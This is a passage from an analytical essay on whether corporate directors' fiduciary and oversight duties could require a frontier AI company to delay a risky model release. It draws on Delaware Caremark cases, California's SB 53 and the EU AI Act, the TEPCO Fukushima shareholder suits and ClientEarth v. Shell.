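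As a fallback, he proposed a pilot programme that would apply the wider duty only to systemically significant companies, meaning those with an outsized effect on the economy. A frontier AI company would be an obvious candidate.

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. No Delaware decision had explicitly said that directors serve stockholders only as investors in that one company, and he thought this was because everyone took it for granted. But many rulings made sense only on that assumption. In *Revlon*, many of the noteholders were probably still stockholders, yet the court faulted the directors for protecting them as noteholders. In merger cases, courts do not ask whether the target's stockholders also own shares in the buyer, although a diversified investor would not much care which side got the better price. And courts have generally trusted directors more when they own shares in the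 company, whereas under McRitchie's theory those shares would be grounds for suspicion.

As a trial judge, Laster was bound by these Delaware Supreme Court rulings, and he did not want to depart from them anyway. He cited work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. If rival companies all cut output and raised prices, investors who owned all of them would profit at customers' expense. The same danger exists in AI, where a fund that owned all the leading labs might welcome a joint slowdown because it made the world safer or because it ended a price war.

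Laster also thought corporate law was the wrong tool. Delaware has about a million people, and a company that disliked its rules could incorporate in another state. He thought harm to outsiders was a job for regulators, who can bind every company. This is a good argument, but it is less convincing when regulators fall behind the technology, and Strine himself had argued by 2021 that companies use their power to weaken the rules meant to restrain them. Laster mentioned this change of emphasis in a footnote but did not change his conclusion. He did not analyse the pilot programme separately, and called it a bold request even if it covered only systemically significant companies.

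As an alternative, Laster suggested using the company's charter, which can limit its purpose to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, restrict the directors' powers, or redirect their duties towards diversified investors. He drafted sample wording for each. By the same logic, an ordinary AI company's charter could probably forbid it to release a model before certain tests. Such a provision is useful to founders who want to commit themselves early. It would have done little for McRitchie, because amending a charter takes the support of the board and normally a majority of the votes, and Zuckerberg controlled a majority of Meta's votes.

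Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a note by one of the law firms that defended Meta, presents the ruling as confirming a basic principle. There is no sign that McRitchie appealed, and Midpage's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an entry in a legal research database, lists no later history for the case. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore not ruled on his theory directly, though it would have to reinterpret many of its own decisions to accept it.

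### If the shareholders would die too

Some of the disasters that AI companies warn about would kill their own shareholders. Suppose the company in the example has a million shareholders, and all of them would die in such a disaster. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than US regulators typically use, their lives are worth $10 trillion, and cutting the risk by half a percentage point is worth $50 billion to them. Most shareholders would surely give up $10,000, the average amount each would lose, to reduce their own chance of dying by that much.

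Yet on a strict reading of *McRitchie*, the directors cannot count this benefit for its own sake. Laster wrote that stockholders entrust a company with their capital, not with "their hopes and dreams". He relied on cases in which stockholders had a second relationship with the company. In one, the majority owners dismissed a chief executive who held 15% of the shares. The executive could sue over his employment contract, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that losing his job did not wrong him as a stockholder. If his job did not count, it is hard to see why a stockholder's survival would, since the company's financial loss is the same $500 billion whether or not its shareholders survive.

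A court probably would not go that far. The earlier cases were about money, and in most of them one group of stockholders wanted something the others did not, whereas all stockholders share an interest in staying alive. The *eBay* judge remarked that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected by their decisions, there would have been no one to object, so a delay that every stockholder supported should be legally safe. The hard case is a large public company in which a few stockholders would rather take the risk. No court seems to have faced it, and a board could avoid the problem by also giving ordinary business reasons, if it believed them.

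### Subsidiaries and Google DeepMind

A wholly owned subsidiary has only one shareholder, its parent company. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that the subsidiary's directors need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. In *Trenwick* (2006), which Laster cites, a judge dismissed claims that directors had wronged a solvent subsidiary by favouring its parent over its creditors. If the parent wants a product released and the release is lawful, the subsidiary's directors cannot refuse by citing their duty to the subsidiary.

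Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is in roughly the position of an ordinary company. It describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, in much the same language as OpenAI and Anthropic. But its parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, as Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of the three companies for the AI Now Institute. A mission statement on a website does not change whom directors serve. Lévesque thinks all three companies settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests, so the difference in structure matters less than it seems.

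DeepMind was a London company when Google bought it in 2014, so English law could matter if a decision fell to the directors of an English subsidiary. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members and, in doing so, have regard to the community and the environment. The subsidiary's only member would be another company in the Alphabet group.

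A large parent company can have more reason for restraint because it has more to lose. If the model in the example belonged to a group worth $4 trillion, and the disaster would destroy the whole group, halving the risk would reduce the owners' expected loss by $20 billion. The owners' financial interests alone would then justify the delay, which would cost $10 billion. But limited liability protects parent companies as well as individual investors. If the parent could let the subsidiary go bankrupt and keep its other businesses, it would risk only what the subsidiary was worth.

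DeepMind's leaders can hold back a model only as long as Alphabet's executives and board agree, and Alphabet's directors owe a duty of loyalty to its stockholders.

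## The duty to oversee serious risks

Directors breach the duty of oversight if they make no attempt to find out whether their company is breaking the law, or if they learn that it is and do nothing. Delaware courts treat this duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so directors can be disloyal without making any decision. Lawyers often call it the Caremark duty, after the case that established it. In an ordinary company, it comes closer than any other fiduciary duty to requiring a board to act on a danger, so it is the obvious place to look for a legal obligation to slow the development of dangerous technology.

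### From Caremark to Stone

Until the 1990s, directors of Delaware companies could generally trust their employees to obey the law unless something made them suspicious. That changed with a case about Caremark International, a health-care company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Caremark paid about $250 million, and stockholders sued its directors for carelessly letting the alleged misconduct happen.

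Judge Allen approved a settlement of *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* in 1996 under which the directors paid nothing. He thought the stockholders had a weak case, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that would bring the company's legal problems to their attention. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do this would make them liable.

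Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court turned his opinion into the test that courts still use. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court said directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and no warnings had reached them.

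*Stone* also settled that a failure of oversight is a breach of loyalty, whereas the plaintiffs in *Caremark* had sued over a lack of care. The distinction matters because exculpation clauses do not cover bad faith, so directors could have to pay damages themselves.

Because that consequence is harsher, the plaintiff has to prove much more. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a Court of Chancery opinion, explains that even gross negligence is not enough, and that directors who try to set up and follow a reasonable monitoring system have met their basic duty. A director who forgets to read a safety report is careless, but one who deliberately leaves it unread, knowing that reading it is part of the job, is acting in bad faith.

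Directors seldom leave written evidence that they are ignoring their duties, so plaintiffs look for gaps in the company's records. Before suing, stockholders can ask to inspect some of these records, including board minutes. If a food company's minutes contain no reference to food safety, a judge may infer that the board never discussed it.

The judge usually draws such inferences when deciding a motion to dismiss, assuming that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asking whether they would amount to a breach. Directors who lose the motion must keep defending the case, but they have not been found liable. Many settle at that point.

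### Ice cream, a cancer drug and the 737 MAX

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. A stockholder sued, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had not. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) lists the lack of a board committee focused on food safety among the key allegations. Managers did report to the board on general operations, but JD Supra notes that they could choose whether to mention food safety. The Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for a company like Blue Bell and held that the directors needed a reporting system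 that did not depend on managers' discretion. Blue Bell's compliance with routine food regulations was not enough, because it did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

The case went to trial in February 2026. An executive who had once run quality control testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011, but that the chief executive stopped further testing and sold the ice cream, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Paul Kruse, who had run the company since 2004, testified that its leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met every month. After the trial but before the judgment, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though the testimony about reporting had surprised the court. If that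 forecast is right, the case that revived the duty of oversight in 2019 will end without proof that the directors breached it.

Clovis Oncology's board did have a reporting system. The company was developing a lung cancer drug, and its clinical trial rules counted a patient as responding only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. The stockholders alleged that managers also counted unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective, and that the directors saw reports revealing this and did nothing. When the real figures came out, the share price collapsed. In October 2019 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim proceed, ruling that the stockholders had adequately alleged a substantial likelihood of liability. The closest parallel at an AI company would be a board whose briefing papers show that staff are not running safety tests the way the company has told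 regulators they are.

Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, the stockholders' allegations centred on the lack of a formal system for monitoring safety and of regular safety reports to the board. The stockholders also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem and afterwards accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claims against the directors. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

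### Boeing's second case

As part of the settlement, Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting.

Then, in January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back. The stockholders sued again, listing 95 pages of reports to the directors about inexperienced workers, defective parts, poor record-keeping and other problems. Zurn, who had also heard the first case, dismissed the second one in August 2026.

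Zurn held that many of these reports described ordinary business risks, and that others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. The most troubling reports concerned workers who wrongly certified that they had completed a step. Directors learned from a 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that the company's efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. She still saw no bad faith, because management was looking for the causes and trying new remedies. A board can apparently watch a safety problem persist for years without breaching this duty, as long as someone is genuinely trying to fix it.

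The stockholders also argued that the directors had approved a production schedule that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. No Delaware court has come much closer to ruling on how fast a company may proceed with a dangerous product. Zurn replied that monthly production targets are business decisions and that judges presume directors make them in good faith. She added that Boeing had repeatedly delayed its targets, sometimes because of defects. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) stresses that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. The delays helped the directors' defence, but Zurn did not say that they would have been liable without the delays.

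Skadden presents the ruling as a reaffirmation of existing law, while *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that it reduces their exposure to such claims. Zurn used the established test, so Skadden seems right that the rule has not changed. But the decision makes it harder to use a well-informed board's own briefing papers as evidence against it. That is probably good for safety, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer written warnings if every one could become evidence of disloyalty.

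### Officers

The head of safety at an AI company usually learns about a dangerous test result long before the board does. Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight and breach it only if they act in bad faith. The stockholders alleged that the company's global head of human resources had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had consciously ignored the warning signs. Laster ruled that these allegations were enough to state a claim against him.

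An officer's oversight duty normally covers only that officer's own area, and it includes reporting serious warnings to more senior officers or the board. In a 2025 case about the drug company Teligent, the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim against the chief financial officer because the alleged failures were outside his job, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). A head of safety who hid an alarming evaluation from the board could not use that defence, because the evaluation would fall within their own area.

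### Breaking the law and taking a risk

The duty of oversight is much stronger when the danger is that the company will break the law. The most extreme example is *Massey* (2011). An explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 miners, and stockholders alleged that the chief executive, who dominated the board, had knowingly flouted mine-safety laws to save money. Strine, again the judge, wrote that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law. This holds even when the profits exceed the fines.

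Strine thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but he refused to block the sale of Massey to another company. Because of that sale, the stockholders later lost their standing to sue on Massey's behalf. The court dismissed the case in 2017, and no court found the directors liable.

Citigroup lost billions of dollars when the market for risky mortgages collapsed, and its stockholders accused the directors of ignoring signs of the collapse. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims. It reasoned that judges can hardly ever tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a business risk correctly, and that companies have to take risks to make money.

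In the SolarWinds case (2022), hackers had put malicious code into software that the company distributed to thousands of customers. The stockholders alleged that the board had gone about two years without hearing a report on cybersecurity. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical for such a company, but he dismissed the suit because the directors had not let the company break any law and their committees' poor reporting did not amount to bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report* notes that the oversight claims that survive have generally involved violations of law or something similar.

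Zurn quotes a 2023 decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." This distinction is a problem for new technology because a hazard can be enormous before any legislature has dealt with it. Directors of an AI company with no applicable safety statute would have had a firmer duty to watch for bribery than for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

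The SolarWinds judge wrote that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could imagine an extreme hypothetical case in which directors' bad faith would justify it. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that an AI application could plausibly be such a case because the potential harm is so large. But a stockholder would still have to prove bad faith, with evidence that the directors knew they had a duty to deal with the danger and chose not to. With that evidence, a danger of mass death would seem extreme enough to fit the judge's hypothetical.

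### How often oversight suits succeed

*Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examines every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and concludes that courts rarely impose liability, even though the doctrine has changed how boards behave. A lawyer at Hogan Lovells told Legal Dive that virtually no oversight claims survived a motion to dismiss before 2019, and only a handful did in the next few years. He attributed the increase to stockholders' better use of company records.

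The number of judgments understates the pressure on directors, however, because the strongest cases tend to settle. The suit over Facebook's privacy failures is the best example. In 2012 Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, to get users' permission before sharing their data. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) recounts that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained tens of millions of users' data, and that the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the agreement. In the suit, stockholders said the directors had failed to oversee Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg.

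The trial began on 16 July 2025. Caremark claims had never reached trial before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified, and the court approved the deal in April 2026. The defendants denied all the allegations but agreed to a $190 million payment to the company, about 2.4% of the $8 billion the stockholders had sought. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the money came from liability insurance.

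Facebook's directors paid nothing themselves, even in what one of the plaintiffs called the second-largest settlement ever in a Delaware derivative suit. Directors may worry more about having to testify than about the money. Without Facebook's agreement with the FTC, much of the dispute would have been about whether the company took too many risks with its users' privacy, which is the kind of question that Delaware judges decline to answer.

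### New laws on frontier AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI. The outcome of the first such claim may depend on whether a statute covers the risk. Three recent laws have made parts of catastrophic-risk management a matter of legal compliance rather than business risk.

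| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
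| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure |

SB 53 covers the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident. These include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control. The company writes its own framework, but the law requires it to follow the framework once it has published it. This puts the company in much the same position as Facebook after its 2012 agreement. If a framework requires a particular test before release, and the directors knowingly let the company skip it, they are knowingly letting it break the law. The fine is at most $1 million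 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier AI company, but under *Massey* directors cannot treat it as a cost of doing business.

SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to remain ignorant. Large developers must let staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. California in effect requires part of the reporting system that Blue Bell allegedly lacked.

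The law does not set a safe level of risk or a minimum testing period. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Such changes can be substantial, as when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. A board may therefore be able to relax inconvenient rules lawfully before a release, though it would have to explain the change publicly.

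The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A board that knew of such a risk would have had to hold the model back. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act much closer to California's.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the danger itself, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice as a way to show compliance. Under the code, a developer goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The developer largely writes the criteria for that judgment, so its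 board still has much discretion. A Delaware court would probably treat a knowing breach of European law much like a knowing breach of American law, but no AI case has tested this.

These statutes also give directors more to monitor, and AI companies may use AI to do some of the monitoring. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors do not need to understand how such a system works internally but need to check periodically whether it is reliable. If the system reports nothing unusual while employees keep complaining, the mismatch is a warning. Directors who received no alert did not consciously ignore one, though they may have consciously ignored signs that the system was broken.

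### The six-month delay again

Suppose the imagined AI company's directors never hear about the safety staff's one-in-a-thousand estimate or the case for a six-month delay. The board has no safety committee and no regular agenda item on safety, and the chief executive decides what to tell the directors. The company releases the model on schedule, and the disaster happens.

Those facts are close to the allegations about Blue Bell and Teligent. In the Teligent case, the court said a board fails the basic requirement if managers can choose whether to report on central compliance risks, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. Before 2026, the AI company's directors could have answered that no law governed the risk and that SolarWinds' directors had won. Now that a California statute requires a framework, a stockholder's claim against a board with no means of learning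 whether the company follows it would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The directors could have avoided the claim by creating a committee, putting safety on the agenda and requiring managers to report, none of which would have forced them to wait six months.

Now suppose the board has a good reporting system. Two weeks before the launch, a safety researcher writes to every director that the company has skipped a test its published framework requires, and attaches the evidence. No director replies. This is a much stronger case than the second claim in Boeing, because the warning is specific, concerns a violation of law, and goes unanswered.

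Even a partial response might not be enough. In *Brewer v. Turner*, a former lawyer at a large bank wrote to its holding company's directors that its overdraft fees were illegal and that they were looking for ways to replace the revenue instead of ending the practice. The directors took some steps to investigate, but the Court of Chancery found that the allegations could still amount to bad faith, the National Law Review reports. The AI company's directors would need to find out whether the researcher was right and, if so, have the test done or lawfully change the framework. If the framework required the test before release and the test took six weeks, the duty of oversight would compel them to delay the launch for those six weeks, but no longer than compliance required.

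If the researcher had written only that a one-in-a-thousand risk was too high, the directors' silence would be less clearly unlawful, because they would be ignoring a danger to thousands of people but not necessarily a violation of any law. A stockholder would have to persuade the court that this was the extreme case the SolarWinds judge had in mind.

In the last version, the directors examine the staff's estimate closely, confirm that the company has followed its framework, and vote to release the model. The minutes record that they know about the risk, expect a less careful rival to release something similar within months, and have ordered closer monitoring after the launch. Because the minutes show that the directors knew about the danger and dealt with it, they have almost certainly complied with the duty of oversight, and a later catastrophe would not change that.

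If the same minutes also recorded that the release would violate the framework and that the fine was worth paying, they would be disastrous for the directors, because they would be a written admission of the kind of conduct alleged in *Massey*.

Texas's S.B. 29 applies to SpaceX, where Delaware's cases would at most be persuasive authority. SpaceX's directors could still be liable for knowingly skipping a legally required test, but probably not for failing to ask about a lawful risk.

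The duty of oversight can therefore require a board to learn about a catastrophic risk and respond to it, but the response can be more testing, better security or a reasoned decision to go ahead. Directors normally decide how long to wait, unless a law or legally binding framework makes release depend on something the company has not yet done. After the 2024 accident, it was the Federal Aviation Administration that capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month.

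## Lawsuits over directors' failure to halt a dangerous activity

Boeing's stockholders mostly faulted the directors for how they monitored a danger. Shareholders in Japan and England have argued more directly that directors should have stopped or curtailed a dangerous activity, even though no regulator had told them to stop it. In the largest of these cases, which followed the Fukushima nuclear disaster, a trial court ordered four former executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen (about $97 billion at the time), but an appeal court ruled three years later that they owed nothing.

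### The warning about Fukushima

In July 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes that could cause large tsunamis on the Pacific coast. It estimated about a 20% chance of such an earthquake in the next 30 years along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, and about a 6% chance of one off Fukushima. The seismologists knew of only three such earthquakes in the previous 400 years, none of them off Fukushima. But the trench has much the same structure along that whole stretch, so they thought the next one could happen anywhere on it. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or fairly low, on a scale from A to D.

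Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. The company had planned for a tsunami of no more than 5.7 metres. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO used the 2002 assessment to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, according to the Tokyo High Court's judgment on the Courts of Japan website.

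On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's civil engineers explained this result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, for more than an hour and a half. The figure astonished him. The engineers said the assessment gave no clear evidence for its view of the trench, but they could not rule that view out, and the experts reviewing the plant's safety would insist on it. Keeping the water off the site would take a wall about 10 metres high. That summer Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question first, which would take about three years. In the meantime TEPCO kept the reactors running and built nothing that could withstand a wave that high.

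In February 2009 a manager mentioned to the chairman, the president and other executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked him who thought so or why.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. Water flooded the buildings that housed the electrical equipment, the cooling systems failed and three reactors melted down. At the peak, about 165,000 people were evacuees from the official zones, according to a later Japanese court judgment about a different plant.

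### The 2022 award

TEPCO shareholders brought a derivative suit in March 2012, and in 2017 they raised their claim to 22 trillion yen. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto, another former vice president, the former president and the former chairman to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, including 7.08 trillion for victims' compensation, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning. The four men could have paid only a tiny fraction of this. The award was thought to be the largest in a Japanese civil suit, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025).

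Kaido (2022), in *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, explains the court's reasoning from the point of view of the shareholders, whom he represented. The court held that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote chance of a severe accident, because such an accident could lead to the collapse of the country. Directors therefore had to act on a warning once it had a reliable scientific basis. The 2002 assessment met this standard because a state body had produced it and many of Japan's leading seismologists had debated it in three successive committees, while rival theories about the trench were only hypotheses.

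The court accepted that Muto's decision to seek a second opinion made some sense, but it did not accept running the reactors for years without protection while he waited for the answer. The directors could have had the main buildings and the rooms with vital equipment made watertight, and the court thought TEPCO could have finished this work before March 2011. The court could therefore hold the directors liable without deciding that they should have shut down the plant.

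A fifth executive, Akio Komori, had also breached his duty but paid nothing. His breach began only around July 2010, and the court was not convinced that orders given after that date would have prevented the accident.

### The reversal

The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. The presiding judge was Toshikazu Kino, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

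Kino's court agreed that a meltdown would be catastrophic, and that fault did not require foreseeing a wave as large as the real one, only a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground level. But it held that the directors could be at fault only if they could have foreseen such a tsunami clearly enough to know that they had to act promptly.

The court then reasoned that to act promptly, the directors would have had to order a shutdown. If a wave that size could come at any time, nobody could responsibly run the reactors while builders spent years on a sea wall. So the evidence had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared more about its effects on households and businesses than about the risk of an accident.

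Those effects would have been large. The court assumed that the nearby Fukushima Daini plant would have had to close too, because the same calculation showed it flooding. Together the two plants produced about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply power, and national policy favoured nuclear energy.

The court found that the 2002 assessment did not meet that standard. It cited the C grades and noted that neither the government's disaster council nor Fukushima prefecture had used the assessment's view of the trench in its planning. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that it would happen only where one had before. The regulator had not objected when TEPCO postponed the question. Even the engineers who wanted a wall mainly wanted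 it to get through the safety review, and none of them felt that a tsunami was imminent.

The judges also rejected watertight buildings as an alternative. They said that before the disaster, engineers relied mainly on keeping water off a site and would not have trusted sealed doors alone to hold back water several metres deep. The work would also have taken time, and a flood could have come before it was finished.

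This last argument is a fair caution against hindsight, since it is easy to pick the right precaution after the flood. But the ruling as a whole has the strange effect that the worse the possible accident, the better the evidence must be before directors have to do anything, because the court demands a more drastic response to a worse accident and better evidence for a more drastic response. Directors who hear of a moderately credible risk of a meltdown therefore have no duty to shut the plant or even to buy better doors. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, prefers the District Court's approach and calls the High Court's much more dangerous, because directors may conclude that nobody will ever hold them accountable for neglecting precautions.

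The High Court did say that, now that Fukushima has happened, a less specific warning should be enough to oblige a nuclear company's directors to act.

The shareholders have appealed to Japan's Supreme Court, Hamabe reports, but their prospects do not look good. In March 2025 the court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president on criminal charges, according to *News Watch*, a bulletin from the anti-nuclear group CNIC. The reliability of the 2002 assessment was central to that case too. The shareholders' appeal appears to be still pending, since *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) gives the High Court's ruling as the latest development in their case.

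### Trying to stop a reactor in advance

Article 360 of Japan's Companies Act lets shareholders ask a court to forbid an act that would breach directors' duties and could do the company irreparable harm. In 2019 shareholders of Hokuriku Electric used it to try to stop the company from restarting its two reactors at Shika, which had been idle since 2011. Their case seemed to grow stronger in January 2024, when an earthquake struck nearby. The company had assumed that at most 96 kilometres of the offshore fault would rupture together, but the rupture was estimated at about 150 kilometres.

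The directors answered that they would restart the reactors only if the nuclear regulator confirmed that the reactors met its standards. They also argued that keeping them shut would breach their duty, because an overwhelming majority of shareholders wanted a restart. Proposals against nuclear power had won between 3% and 6% of the vote at annual meetings. The Toyama District Court rejected the shareholders' request. The presiding judge said that restarting reactors after experts had examined their safety would not normally be a violation, according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*.

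That reasoning protects directors who rely on a regulator's review, but it does not support their claim that they had to restart. It also does little to help an AI company's board in the United States, where no statute requires a comparable safety approval before a model's release.

### ClientEarth v. Shell

English law looks stricter than Delaware's on paper. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in their position, so ordinary carelessness is a breach. Section 232 prevents a company from exempting them from liability for that breach. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they honestly think will promote the company's success, and to have regard to long-term consequences, the company's reputation and the environment.

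But a shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the court must refuse permission if the shareholder has no prima facie case, or if someone trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim.

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, sued the oil company's directors in February 2023. It argued that they had breached both sections by adopting an inadequate plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Mondaq reports that it also criticised their response to a Dutch court order of May 2021. The order required Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but a Dutch appeal court overturned it in 2024. ClientEarth also wanted the English court to recognise more specific duties, including duties to give climate risk appropriate weight and to base decisions about it on a reasonable scientific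 consensus.

Mr Justice Trower refused ClientEarth permission for its derivative action in May 2023, and again in July after a hearing, because it had not shown a prima facie case (Lewis, Blake and colleagues, 2023, *High Court Confirms Refusal Of Permission For ClientEarth Derivative Action*). The directors of a company like Shell have to weigh climate risk against many other considerations, and he held that the law leaves that judgment to them. The specific duties ClientEarth proposed would have fixed the importance of climate risk in advance. ClientEarth had to show that no reasonable director could have chosen Shell's strategy, but it relied mostly on evidence from its own staff, and there was no agreed method for deciding how fast an oil company should change. Trower also suspected that a charity with so few shares was suing to advance its own policies. The Court of Appeal later declined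 to hear the case.

Trower left directors to decide how much weight to give climate risk, though he did not say they could ignore it. A board that had chosen to cut oil production faster could have relied on the same ruling. The Tokyo District Court was much more willing to second-guess directors, but it was judging a disaster that had already happened and that a particular precaution might have prevented.

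### When a warning becomes a duty to stop

None of these courts laid down a general test, but the same four questions run through their reasoning.

| Question | Tokyo District Court | Tokyo High Court | English High Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| How credible was the warning? | An official assessment by leading experts was enough | It had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown | The dispute was about the response, not the science |
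| How severe was the harm? | So severe that directors had to guard against remote chances | So severe that only a shutdown would do | One consideration among many |
| Would a lesser precaution do? | Yes, watertight buildings | No, not by the standards of 2008 | For the directors to judge |
| What would stopping cost? | No excuse for years without protection | A major reason to demand better evidence | For the directors to weigh |

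The High Court's figures show why precautions short of a shutdown matter so much. The two Fukushima plants produced roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. TEPCO paid about half a yen per kilowatt-hour for nuclear fuel and between 6.9 and 11.2 yen for fuel at its fossil-fuel plants, so replacing the lost power would have cost 400 billion to 700 billion yen a year.

A 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.2% a year. If every such earthquake caused a 13.3-trillion-yen disaster, the expected loss was about 27 billion yen a year, so a shutdown would have cost at least 15 times what it saved. A shutdown would have paid for itself only if the chance of disaster had been at least 3% a year. But watertight doors that reliably prevented the disaster would have been worth up to 27 billion yen a year, even to a board that cared only about TEPCO's money.

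That conclusion depends far more on which probability estimate the board believed than on the exact price of the doors. In 2004 TEPCO's contractor put the chance of a wave as high as the plant's 10-metre ground at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year, which reduces the expected loss to about 130 million yen. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 200, partly because not every earthquake off Fukushima would flood the plant.

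### Applying the test to AI

At the imagined AI company, a six-month delay would save 90 lives on average if the safety staff's figures are right. Suppose the colleague who disputes those figures thinks the risk is 200 times smaller. By that estimate, the delay would save about half a life on average.

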